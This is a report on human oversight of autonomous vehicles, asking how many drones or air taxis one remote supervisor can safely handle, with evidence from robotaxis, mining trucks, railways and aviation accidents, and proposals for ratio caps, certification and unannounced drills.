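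The ministry adds some duties for companies that carry people, such as having a plan to help the families of casualties. If these companies stop passenger flights for 30 days, they must notify the authority before restarting. The limit for other operations is 180 days. A long break could leave staff out of practice, so the shorter limit may make supervision safer without changing the ratio of aircraft to supervisors.

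### EHang's two operators

EHang's aircraft is the most useful real case because China has approved it to carry people without a pilot on board. Its *Type Certificate Data Sheet* (2023) requires at least two remote operators, plus observers as needed. The original version, from October 2023, allows flights only in daylight, within sight of the remote crew, in reserved airspace and over sparsely populated areas. It also prohibits flights over water or in rain, snow or fog.

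If both operators watch a single aircraft, at $100 an hour each, they would cost $200 per aircraft hour, six times as much as supervision at the 1:3 ratio companies hope to achieve. eVTOL News called some of the restrictions quite strict and suggested that they might make the aircraft less commercially viable.

However, the requirement sets a minimum crew and does not specify how many aircraft that crew may fly at once. The special conditions allow for one control station to control several aircraft, as long as it clearly shows which one the operator is controlling and warns of conflicting flight plans before take-off. They also require the minimum crew to reflect the workload, including in emergencies such as an operator becoming unable to continue, which may be why a second operator is required. Under the Chinese operating rules, a company cannot use a smaller crew than the flight manual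 or operating limits require, and must add people when the risks of the operation require it.

The FAA (2022) described a plan for one pilot to oversee up to 20 Wingcopter 198 US delivery drones, which weigh 53 pounds each. If EHang's two operators oversee only one aircraft, that is 40 times as many people per aircraft. But carrying passengers explains only part of the difference, because the EH216-S is also about 26 times as heavy, and its two operators are a legal minimum, while Wingcopter's 20 drones per pilot was a planned maximum.

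Xinhua's *China issues 1st batch of passenger drone operation certificates* (2025) reported that EHang and its Hefei partner had received the first two operating certificates for autonomous passenger drones. EHang said these cover sightseeing flights that land where they took off, but gave no number of staff per aircraft, so it is unclear whether these later approvals changed that number. The flights do not follow a fixed timetable, so the companies can cancel them in bad weather. A commuter air taxi service would be under more pressure to fly in weather that could cause trouble for several aircraft at once.

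EHang planned to relax the restrictions gradually. According to 50skyshades' *EHang continues to promote operations and commercial deployment of EH216-S*, the company would place extra observers along parts of a route that the operators could not see. Flying out of the operators' sight would therefore require more people on the ground at first, much as happened when UPS moved its pilot to a remote centre.

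Yan (2026) reported in *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* that EHang had completed over 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei by September 2026. In mid-July, the site there was still running trial flights and could not sell tickets to the public. Even with no fatal accidents in 5,000 flights, the true rate could be as high as about one in 1,700 flights, at 95 percent confidence. If EHang kept to the 2023 minimum of two operators on duty for each flight, the record is not evidence that one person could safely oversee three aircraft.

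## Evidence from driverless cars, mines and railways

Pilotless air taxis have flown too little to show how many aircraft one person can safely oversee. Driverless cars, mine trucks and trains have a longer record, often with one person overseeing many vehicles. Most of these vehicles can stop and wait for help when something goes wrong, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. The ratios of vehicles to supervisors used on the ground are therefore useful to aviation mainly where an aircraft can land safely without help.

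### Advice and remote driving

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff help driverless vehicles. The replies distinguish two jobs. In *remote assistance*, a person gives the vehicle information or advice, such as a way around a closed road, and the onboard software decides whether to follow it. In *remote driving*, the person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that Aurora's staff can only advise its driverless trucks. If nobody answers its request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the freeway.

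Waymo also relies on advice from remote agents, who do not watch particular cars. When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a shared pool, and the system assigns an agent trained for that type of question. The average reply takes "a matter of seconds", according to Waymo's letter to Markey, and the agent then returns to the pool. The car keeps driving itself while the request is open and usually resolves the question before the agent answers.

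Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. According to its letter, an operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Remote driving takes all of the operator's attention, so the ratio of operators to cars is 1:1 while it lasts.

Remote driving is also more sensitive to transmission delays. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car moves 1.3 metres at 10 mph and almost nine metres at 65 mph. Average one-way delays at the companies that disclosed them ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. When an agent is only giving advice, these differences probably matter much less than the seconds the agent needs to understand the question.

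An air taxi supervisor who can send a new route but cannot steer is closer to a Waymo agent than to a remote driver. But Wisk's supervisors also monitor their aircraft and talk to air traffic controllers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a comparison between the company's agents and aircraft dispatchers because dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish. The same objection applies to using Waymo's staffing as evidence for Wisk's 1:3 ratio.

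### How many cars per agent

In February 2026, Waymo had a fleet of about 3,000 cars and about 70 agents on duty at any time, or about 43 cars per agent. It withheld its official ratio as confidential.

The figure of 43 includes parked and charging cars, so it is not comparable to a count of aircraft in flight. Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week, or an average of 23,800 miles an hour. If a car averages 15 mph while driving, about 1,590 cars were on the road at a time, or 23 per agent. The ratio may have changed since then, because Waymo expanded from six US cities in February to 15 by August, according to the Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

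In 2023, Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, said it had one remote agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars and answered more than 98 percent of requests within three seconds, according to Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*. Gizmodo reported that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time. At those rates, an agent would be busy between 30 percent of the time (15 cars at 2 percent) and 80 percent (20 cars at 4 percent).

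Cruise could hardly have answered so quickly if it had assigned each agent particular cars. Suppose 17 agents serve 300 cars, and each car needs help 3 percent of the time. The agents are then busy 53 percent of the time, so if each has their own cars, about 53 percent of requests have to wait. If all 17 share the cars, only about 1 percent would have to wait under the standard queueing model.

This evidence strongly supports m:N teams, but only for questions that an agent can answer without knowing the vehicle's history. Anyone in the pool can judge from a camera image whether a lane is closed, but someone who takes over a cargo plane during a diversion needs a briefing first, which uses up much of the time that sharing saves. Sharing also helps less when many vehicles need assistance at once, as in the San Francisco power cut.

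Cruise's cars often requested help before it was certain that they needed it. Aircraft could do the same. For example, a drone could request confirmation that its landing site is clear five minutes before arriving, which would give the supervisor five minutes to answer before the drone had to use energy hovering. But supervisors would get more requests that turn out to be unnecessary.

None of the seven companies told Markey's office how often its vehicles receive help, the figure that would be most useful for aviation. If Waymo's cars had sent a help request every 4.5 miles, as Cruise's did, each agent would have received about 76 requests an hour. At 30 seconds each, those requests would have kept an agent busy 63 percent of the time. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen over time, so the actual load may be much lower.

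According to its letter, Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and can keep their workload manageable by making fewer robotaxis available, bringing in more staff or transferring work to another centre. An air taxi company could likewise adjust the number of aircraft per supervisor during the day by delaying departures when supervisors are busy.

### When the person gives the wrong answer

The companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But his office cited a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

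A driverless car's software can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but it is less able to reject a wrong answer to a question it could not settle itself. An air taxi might detect an object on a landing pad but have to rely on the supervisor to know whether the pad is closed. A supervisor rushing because other aircraft are waiting may be more likely to answer wrongly, so a company should measure the accuracy of answers as well as their speed.

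### Rules for remote staff

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced a bill that would set standards for where remote staff work, how long signals take to reach them and what qualifications they need. It would also require companies to report on their use of these staff. The announcement does not mention a limit on vehicles per person.

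California regulates the staff more directly. Zoox told Markey that its training meets the state's requirements, and Nuro wrote that the state's motor vehicle department reviews Nuro's California-based remote assistants and adds them to the company's permits.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The vehicle must also be able to reach a safe state by itself. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows licensed operators to take responsibility for journeys without a driver, but leaves much of the detail to later regulations. In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued guidelines that limit each remote safety operator to three fully driverless taxis.

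The Chinese limit matches Wisk's planned ratio, but that is weak evidence for either. A remote safety operator who has to watch three cars does a different job from a Waymo agent who waits for questions, and neither job includes radio calls to air traffic control.

Motional wrote in its letter that its remote staff train for about 60 days, while the FAA's proposed Part 108 would require five hours of supervised experience for people who oversee drones. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is large given that both jobs mainly involve helping an automated vehicle with unusual situations.

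### Mine trucks on closed roads

A mine operator can run many driverless trucks with few controllers because it can restrict who enters the site. In a typical system, software assigns each truck a route on a mapped road and keeps other driverless trucks off the stretch that truck is about to use. Crewed vehicles carry equipment that broadcasts their position, and the driverless trucks stop for obstacles their sensors detect. Controllers watch the fleet on a map, change routes and boundaries as the digging moves, and send someone to any truck that cannot continue.

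Published staffing figures differ more than tenfold. The manufacturer Komatsu says in *What people and skills are required for a FrontRunner AHS operation?* that a conventional truck needs five drivers to cover all shifts, while one controller per shift can supervise an entire driverless fleet. The trade publication Skillings repeats another company's claim of about 100 trucks per remote operator. The mining contractor Thiess reports that two or three controllers can manage up to 20 machines, or seven to ten each.

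The Roy Hill mine in Western Australia has 78 driverless trucks, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). A fleet of that size would need one controller per shift on Komatsu's figure and eight to 12 on Thiess's. Some of the difference is probably because Thiess also runs drills and dozers. Komatsu sells the trucks, so it has a reason to emphasise the smallest possible crew.

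The controller is only part of the staff, since Skillings notes that work moves from truck cabs to control rooms, maintenance, networks, safety and software. Skillings also lists causes of driverless truck failures, including wet roads, lost communications, wrongly drawn boundaries and accidental changes of mode. Assigning fewer trucks to each controller would not improve a truck's grip on a wet road, but it might give the controller more time to check boundaries. Those checks matter because one wrong boundary can misdirect every truck that uses the road.

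Incidents in Australia between 2010 and 2021 involving driverless trucks and drills were associated with lost situation awareness, poor communication, too much trust in the automation and high workload, problems also seen in the aviation experiments. But these mining incidents don't show how the accident rate changes with the number of trucks per controller, so they cannot establish that one controller can safely oversee 20 trucks, let alone 100.

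Operating driverless vehicles in mines is most comparable to flying drones over a site that one company controls, such as a large farm or solar plant. Even there, gates don't control all access, because a helicopter can fly in.

### How railways keep trains apart

On a driverless railway, controllers do not have to watch the distance between trains. Engineers divide the line into sections called blocks, and normally only one train may occupy a block at a time. Track equipment detects where the trains are, and the signalling system prevents a second train from entering an occupied block. Some newer systems replace fixed blocks with a protected zone that moves with each train.

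The train receives permission to travel up to a certain point, and its onboard computer calculates when it must start braking to stop there. If the signalling system extends the permission in time, the train continues. Otherwise it brakes automatically. A heavy train travelling at 72 km/h and slowing by 0.1 metres per second every second needs 200 seconds and two kilometres to stop. A driver who saw wagons 500 metres ahead could not stop in time, so signalling is essential even with a driver on board.

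Adding a train therefore gives controllers no extra work in keeping trains apart. On an unattended metro, they manage delays, respond to faults, speak to passengers and send staff to trains. One stalled train can still create a lot of work by delaying all the trains behind it.

The block rule depends on knowing where the whole train is. ATSB's *Ore train collision near Cloncurry final report* (2026) describes a freight train in Queensland that stopped more than 300 metres short of the sign marking its limit. Its rear wagons still obstructed the track, and another train hit them. The line used verbal or written authorities for crewed trains, not automatic train control, so the accident shows what can happen when safety depends on a person stopping the train in the right place.

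Drone companies can reserve sections of airspace in a similar way, but the protection is weaker. Rails keep trains on a known path and make it hard for other vehicles to enter. No physical barrier keeps other aircraft out of reserved airspace, and wind can push a drone out of it.

Driverless trains still depend on staff following procedures. On 2 April 2025, a driverless metro train left Chatswood station in Sydney with a door open and reached 99 km/h before stopping in a tunnel. Australia's national rail safety regulator, ONRSR, examined the system meant to prevent a train from moving with an open door, the procedure for isolating a faulty door, and communication between staff. Someone had to close the door by hand, which on an air taxi would require passengers' help.

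### The Pilbara collision

Rio Tinto runs about 50 driverless trains in the Pilbara region of Western Australia, according to MQ World. On 13 May 2024, one of them ran into a line of stationary ore wagons.

*A catastrophic failure of safety systems* (2024), by the workers' union, the Mining and Energy Union, gives the most detailed account. It describes a driverless train with 240 wagons that had broken in two, leaving 222 on the track. A relief locomotive needed special permission, called an on-site override, to approach them. The union believes that controllers mistakenly sent the override to a loaded driverless train behind the wagons.

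A supervisor was supposed to check the command before the controller sent it. The override was also designed for a train with a driver, who would have had 30 seconds to respond before the train braked. The driverless train had nobody on board to notice the mistake. Six workers were near the other end of the wagons, but nobody was hurt.

The union says a radio warning went out at about 12:10 a.m. and the collision happened at about 12:23. If those times are right, someone knew of the danger about 13 minutes before the impact but did not manage to stop the train. Giving each controller fewer trains might not have helped, but software that blocked this override from being sent to a driverless train probably would have.

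Rio Tinto disputed the danger and said nobody had been nearby. Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024) reported that the company suspended the override but considered its signalling, driverless system and procedures safe.

In its first statement, quoted by Mining Magazine, the regulator (ONRSR) said that a recovery train had hit the train it was sent to collect. In its annual report, it instead said that a driverless train had collided with standing wagons, which agrees with the union on that point. ONRSR was investigating whether the way the company managed changes to the system had affected safety. Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case* reported that the national accident investigators would not pursue the case, so the union's explanation of the cause remains unconfirmed.

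Aircraft also need exceptions to their normal protections, for example to let a rescue drone enter closed airspace. Each exception lets a person bypass the automation, and a supervisor with many aircraft has more chances to select the wrong aircraft.

### When stopping does not make a vehicle safe

In July 2026, the US road safety regulator told robotaxi companies to keep their cars from blocking emergency crews, as WTAG's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026) reported. Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) described proposed federal standards with the same aim. A car that stops in a traffic lane may protect its passengers but delay an ambulance.

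Stopping can also be dangerous for the people in the car. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a high-speed road at 2 mph. The company told Markey it had never used the tool outside training.

An automatic stop does not always keep a train still. In November 2018, a crewed BHP ore train with 268 wagons lost contact with the monitor at its rear and braked automatically (The New Daily, 2019). While the driver was outside, the brakes released and the train rolled away. Controllers about 1,500 kilometres away in Perth eventually diverted it to make it derail.

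| Vehicle | Safe state | What keeps it apart from others | Time to respond | Who calls for help | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Parked out of traffic | Its own sensors and software | Seconds to avoid delays, often longer when parked | Usually the car or a passenger | 15–20 at Cruise, about 43 in Waymo's fleet |
| Mine truck | Stopped on a closed road | Assigned routes, position signals and sensors | Often minutes, at the cost of lost production | The truck's software or site staff | 7–10 at Thiess, about 100 claimed elsewhere |
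| Driverless train | Stopped with brakes secured on protected track | Signalling | Often minutes, but less in a fire | The train's software, passengers or track staff | No clear figure |
| Delivery drone | Landed on clear ground | Planned routes and detect and avoid | Seconds for traffic, minutes for a landing site | The drone's software or ground staff | Approvals of up to 100 |
| Air taxi | Landed at a usable site | Detect and avoid and air traffic control | Seconds for traffic, minutes for a landing site | The aircraft's software, controllers or passengers | 3 planned by Wisk |

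### When a landing can replace a stop

An aircraft can wait for its supervisor only until it has just enough energy left to land by itself:

time available to the supervisor = flying time left − time needed to reach a usable landing site and land

Suppose an air taxi can fly for another ten minutes and needs four to reach a site and land. The supervisor has six minutes to suggest a better option before the aircraft must start its automatic landing. If three such air taxis need help at once and each case takes three minutes, the supervisor can handle only two in time. The third lands by itself, and its passengers arrive in the wrong place. Similarly, an Aurora truck that gets no answer pulls off the freeway.

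Automatic landing can greatly reduce the harm from late answers. Suppose an aircraft needs help every 100 flight hours and the supervisor answers too late one time in 50. If every late answer led to a crash, there would be one crash per 5,000 flight hours. If the aircraft could land safely by itself in 999 of 1,000 of those cases, there would be one crash per 5 million flight hours.

That calculation does not account for events, such as storms, that can both delay the supervisor and make landing harder. Storing the landing plan on board makes a lost link less of a problem, but interference with satellite navigation could still prevent the aircraft from finding the site. A plan that depends on the same network, sensor or landing pad as the normal flight may therefore fail when the aircraft needs it.

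Waymo says its remote staff are not there to prevent collisions, because the car has to brake or swerve by itself. A company can use robotaxi staffing as a guide only if its aircraft can also avoid other traffic by themselves when they have only seconds to react. Even then, the comparison does not hold if a motor or flight-control fault prevents a controlled landing.

Small drones are the easiest aircraft to make comparable to ground vehicles because they can land in many places and carry nobody. Air taxis need more space and a way for passengers to get out safely. Large cargo planes usually need a runway, which may be far away. If such a plane has 45 minutes of fuel left and needs 35 to reach a runway and land, its supervisor has ten minutes to respond, even though the plane can stay in the air much longer than most drones.

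A company could deliberately leave requests unanswered during trials to test whether landing works as a substitute for stopping. As with late responses, it would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be confident that fewer than one in 1,000 landings fail. The trials should include closed landing sites, lost links and several aircraft landing at once, because supervisors are most likely to answer late in such cases, and 3,000 landings on an empty pad in good weather would reveal little about them.

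## When one person can no longer oversee the fleet in practice

A company can put one supervisor in charge of 30 aircraft whether or not that person can influence what happens to them. This may do no harm if the aircraft can handle every problem on their own, but it is dangerous if the company relies on the supervisor to catch what the software misses, because the supervisor may be unable to do so.

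### Four conditions

Oversight is meaningful if the supervisor notices problems in time, understands them, has the authority and usable controls to act on them, and improves the outcome often enough to justify relying on a person.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, contrasts three cases in which operators fell short for different reasons. In one, from the 1980s, technicians using the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine could not notice the problem because a software error made the machine indicate that it had not delivered a dose when it had. They repeated the treatment and gave patients massive overdoses.

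At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators knew something was wrong but misunderstood it, partly because the control room did not directly show how much cooling water one of the tanks held. They thought the system held too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor core melted. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the pilots had working controls, but one pushed his stick forward while the other pulled his back, and neither could feel what the other was doing. The airliner crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

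A supervisor has to get every step right to deal with an urgent problem. If they notice 90 percent of urgent problems in time, understand 80 percent of those, and send a working command for 95 percent of the ones they understand, they will deal with only 68 percent overall.

Three Mile Island also shows that an intervention can make things worse. A supervisor therefore improves safety only if:

share of events the software gets wrong × chance of a rescue > share it gets right × chance that the supervisor spoils the outcome

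Suppose the software mishandles two of every 1,000 urgent events, and the supervisor rescues one of those two aircraft but loses two of the other 998 by mistakenly overriding the software. The fleet would be safer without the supervisor. As the software improves, the supervisor must make fewer of these mistakes to keep the fleet safer than the software alone would. If the software mishandled only one event in 10,000 and the supervisor rescued half of those aircraft, the supervisor's mistaken overrides could cause a loss in no more than about one event in 20,000.

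### Thirty aircraft and 20 seconds

Suppose one supervisor oversees 30 aircraft, and an urgent problem needs a response within 20 seconds. If the supervisor divides attention equally, each aircraft gets two minutes per hour, but only two thirds of a second in those 20 seconds. If the supervisor checks the aircraft in turn for two seconds each, a full round takes a minute. Without an alert, the supervisor would get to the affected aircraft too late in two out of three cases.

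With an alert, the supervisor doesn't have to search for the aircraft that needs attention. The times below combine the allowances in the security-drone study with the two to three seconds that NASA's Reaper pilots needed to select an aircraft.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Take in the alert | 5 seconds |
| Find and select the aircraft | 3 seconds |
| Send a command | 2 seconds |
| Aircraft changes mode | 2 seconds |
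| Left for diagnosis | 8 seconds |

In those eight seconds, the supervisor has to check that the alert is real, work out what caused it and choose a response. If breaking off from another task takes eight seconds, no time is left. On average, NASA's pilots would have met this deadline for a single traffic conflict, but when two aircraft had conflicts at once, they would have reached the second aircraft about ten seconds too late.

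Cutting the fleet from 30 aircraft to ten would make overlapping alerts rarer, but it would not lengthen the eight seconds available for diagnosis, because none of the steps in the table depends on fleet size. If each aircraft raised an urgent alert every ten flight hours, the chance of another alert within 20 seconds would fall from 1.6 percent to 0.5 percent. Giving the aircraft a way to stay safe for two minutes would help much more, since it would leave 108 seconds for diagnosis.

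### Quiet shifts and reliable software

*Vigilance*, the ability to stay alert for rare signals, tends to fade during long quiet periods. Better automation can make this worse because it leaves the supervisor with fewer problems to handle. ASSURE's experts expected one unexpected event per drone per week. If each drone flies 33 hours a week and handles 95 percent of these events by itself, a supervisor with 30 drones gets a case about every 22 hours. With six hours at the screen per shift, that is one case in nearly four shifts. If the drones handle 99 percent, the supervisor waits about 18 shifts between cases.

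The drone experiments were too short to measure how attention holds up over shifts like these. Wing's pilots worked for 60 minutes at a time and NASA's for 40. Even so, four of Wing's six pilots apparently overlooked a change in the wind. According to Aptima's summary of a talk by Julie Adams, Wing's pilots had their lowest overall workload when two crewed aircraft approached, but their situation awareness also fell. The complacency of control-room supervisors in the security-drone tests also suggests that attention can lapse. ASSURE found no significant effect of shift length, but it simulated the supervisor with a computer model that did not account for boredom.

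People may also stop checking software that is nearly always right. Elish describes the Uber crash of March 2018, in which a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in safety features were off while Uber's software drove. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, but video showed her looking down until just before the impact. She was supervising only one vehicle, so even a one-to-one ratio does not guarantee attention.

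Someone who has not been actively controlling an aircraft may also need time to work out what is happening. On Flight 447, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. They could have recovered by lowering the nose, but one of them kept raising it, and the airliner hit the ocean four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze. Two of the three pilots had flown mostly highly automated Airbuses, so a lack of practice at manual flying may have contributed.

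The warnings also misled the pilots. When the nose was too high, the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Lowering the nose made the readings valid again, so the correct action set off the warning. A drone supervisor who only has to choose a landing site has an easier task, and four minutes is not an estimate of how long that would take. But the supervisor would start with less information than pilots in a cockpit, and might have 29 other aircraft to watch.

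### Who takes the blame

Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who bears the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas this person protects the reputation of the technology and, often, of the organisation behind it.

Soon after the Uber crash, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators described the software failures two months later. By contrast, the public did not learn of the Therac-25 accidents until nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the error to the manufacturer's software. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mostly right after well-publicised accidents, before anyone has examined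 the whole system.

Operators can still be at fault under this concept. The Flight 447 pilots made a fatal mistake, and the Predator B pilot at Nogales skipped a checklist but also had to work with indistinct alarms and consoles that kept freezing. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, so the cases do not show that operators usually lose in court.

A supervisor of many drones could easily end up in this position. Suppose two of 30 drones raise alerts at the same time and the second hits a roof. The log records an alert, a working command button and 25 seconds without a response, so the supervisor looks careless. It leaves out that the company chose to assign 30 drones to one person, and that NASA's trained pilots took about 30 seconds to reach the second aircraft in a similar situation.

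### Authority without accountability

Lacher distinguishes between authority, responsibility and accountability, which can belong to different parties in this example. The drone's software may have the authority to change course while the supervisor remains responsible for a safe flight. Software cannot be accountable, so the supervisor, the company or the manufacturer must answer for its decisions.

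According to Aptima, Lacher told NASA's working group in July 2025 that accountability is separate from legal liability. It can be explicit, as when a regulation names who is accountable, or implicit, as when people infer it from procedures and training. Implicit accountability is especially risky for a supervisor, because if the manual says only that the supervisor "monitors the fleet", anyone can claim after a crash that the supervisor was accountable for the drone that crashed.

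In aviation, who is accountable for keeping aircraft apart already depends on the situation. Under visual flight rules, the aircraft's operator is accountable for keeping clear of other traffic. Under instrument flight rules, air traffic control is accountable when it provides separation, although the operator can still be accountable for failing to follow an instruction. A drone company could similarly specify that the manufacturer is accountable for traffic avoidance and the supervisor for choosing a new landing site.

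At the same meeting, regulators from the United States, Canada, New Zealand, Brazil and Eurocontrol discussed how to keep people out of a moral crumple zone. They expected accountability to stay with the person who put the aircraft in the air and with the business. They also noted that a pilot in command can traditionally break a rule when safety requires it. Even with high automation, that person still has to monitor the flight and be ready to take over, so they need regular tasks to stay aware of it.

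Those tasks take time, which limits how many aircraft one person can supervise. If a supervisor has to spend 20 seconds on each aircraft every five minutes, ten aircraft take up two thirds of the supervisor's time, and 15 take up all of it. The tasks also have to require thought, because a supervisor can repeatedly press a button to confirm "all normal" without checking the aircraft.

### The case for a cap and a person who can intervene

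Designers cannot anticipate every combination of faults, weather and traffic. A drone's software might rule out landing on a sports field, but a supervisor could see on camera that the field is empty while the approved site is full of people. A supervisor with the authority to override the rule might then prevent an injury. Many commenters on the FAA's proposed Part 108 similarly objected that limiting flight coordinators to high-level commands would remove human intervention as a safety backstop, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025). The drone company DroneUp also opposed removing the remote pilot.

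In *FAA Must Prioritize Safety When Allowing “Beyond Visual Line of Sight” Commercial Drones* (2025), the Transportation Trades Department, a group of 39 unions, argued that pilots keep many of their duties when they move to the ground. It wanted remote pilots to hold certificates and to have more than the proposed five hours of supervised experience. Comparable commercial operations require at least 25 hours with a check pilot on flights that earn revenue.

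One reason to cap the number of aircraft per supervisor is that a person cannot use good judgement on an aircraft they never get to. If each aircraft can wait ten minutes for help and each case takes two, one supervisor can reach six aircraft that all need help at once, starting on the sixth at the ten-minute mark. That would justify a cap of six for such problems.

A cap on aircraft per supervisor cannot make a person fast enough to meet a 20-second deadline, and the Uber crash shows that it cannot make them attentive either. It could also make a company complacent, since an inspector might count six aircraft per supervisor and assume that somebody is watching them. If the supervisor has only simple commands, a lower ratio gives them more time to watch each aircraft but no additional means of helping it.

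### The case for certifying the automation

The alternative is to accept that a person cannot catch every urgent failure. The manufacturer would have to show that the aircraft stays safe when nobody responds, and the company would answer for the result. This puts pressure on the organisations that can change the software, routes and staffing, which a supervisor can do little about during a shift. The supervisor would still be useful for replanning and unusual cases. The standards body ASTM similarly describes one person overseeing numerous aircraft and handling only what the automation cannot.

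Part 108 would move partway towards this. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) describes a "corporate responsibility model", in which the company is primarily responsible for safety. Pilot Institute's co-founder Greg Reverdiau, quoted in Commercial UAV News' *How the Drone Industry Is Responding to the BVLOS NPRM*, said that the coordinator would never physically operate the aircraft. Yet the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* still has coordinators directly oversee flights and intervene "if necessary". A coordinator who cannot respond in time might therefore still be blamed, even if the company is primarily responsible.

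Certification can also overlook problems in the handover from software to human. Elish points out that under the certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. On Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected as designed, so by that standard only the pilots had failed. A drone maker could repeat this mistake by certifying software that leaves the hardest problems to a coordinator who is also overseeing 29 other drones. The tests should therefore cover the software and the supervisor together, or assume that no one responds.

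Strong evidence would also take a long time to collect. To show with 95 percent confidence that a drone crashes less than once per million flight hours, a company would need about three million hours without a crash. With 30 drones in the air around the clock, that takes more than 11 years. Simulations can provide some of the evidence, but only about failures that someone thought to simulate. The Transportation Trades Department opposed letting companies declare that their own collision avoidance works, and wanted the FAA to validate it. Holding the company responsible does not replace such checks, because a penalty after a crash does not help the people injured.

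Certification is easier to justify when an aircraft needs a response within seconds, and a capped ratio when the aircraft can wait several minutes and the supervisor has a useful choice to make. A regulator could require companies to list each type of problem, who must respond and how long they have. If a company made the supervisor responsible for responding to a problem within 20 seconds, it would have to prove that its supervisors can do so with the whole fleet in the air.

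### Drills and records

Unannounced drills could provide that proof. The company could add a simulated aircraft to a supervisor's real fleet and give it a fault without saying which aircraft was simulated. The software would record when the supervisor noticed the fault, what they thought was wrong and when they sent a command. Some drills should come late in a quiet shift and others during another alert, and all should stop immediately if a real aircraft needs help.

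If ten supervisors each had one drill a week, the company would get 520 results a year. Even if no responses were late, the true rate of late responses could be as high as 0.6 percent, so the drills could more easily show that a system is weak than that it is very reliable. The drills would probably also keep supervisors more alert, which is useful but means the results apply only while the drills continue. The unions suggested something like the *line checks* that examiners carry out on airline flights. These could reveal bad habits, but people tend to pay more attention when an examiner is sitting beside them.

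The company could test whether the supervisor makes a difference by running the same faults in a simulator with the supervisor's commands disconnected. If just as many aircraft land safely, the supervisor adds no safety in those scenarios. The company might still need the supervisor for other problems, but should not count them as a safeguard against these faults.

Real interventions should get the same comparison. A reviewer could replay each one in a simulator without the supervisor's command and record whether the command helped, harmed or made no difference. The record should also include cases in which the software was wrong and the supervisor did nothing. Otherwise, a supervisor who never intervenes would have a perfect score. Aptima reports that members of NASA's working group proposed measuring the quality of a resolution as well as delays, but they noted that someone has to decide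 who judges quality. A reviewer from outside the company would have less reason to record a harmful intervention as harmless.

The group has also started writing the ratio as m:E:N, where E stands for exceptions, or events that need a response. One subgroup has sorted exceptions by seven characteristics and plans to simulate how they accumulate. Those simulations could suggest harder drills than responding to a single low battery on a calm day.

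Part 108 would provide some of the necessary records. According to the FAA, companies would have to log each flight's date, time, duration and assigned staff. An inspector could use these logs to work out how many drones a coordinator was actually overseeing at once. But the FAA's summary of required records does not mention alert times, response times or interventions, so the logs might not show whether the coordinator noticed any faults.

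Supervisors may know about problems that are never logged. According to DroneXL, Pilot Institute recommended supplementing manufacturers' reports with a system modeled on NASA's voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System. With such a system, a supervisor could report missing two alerts in one busy hour before the same lapse caused a crash.

A company can also test whether a supervisor has the authority to stop all launches. It could run a drill that requires a stop during a busy lunch hour, without telling the managers on duty beforehand. If the supervisor asks a manager for permission first, or a manager restarts the launches before anyone has found the fault, the supervisor lacks that authority in practice.
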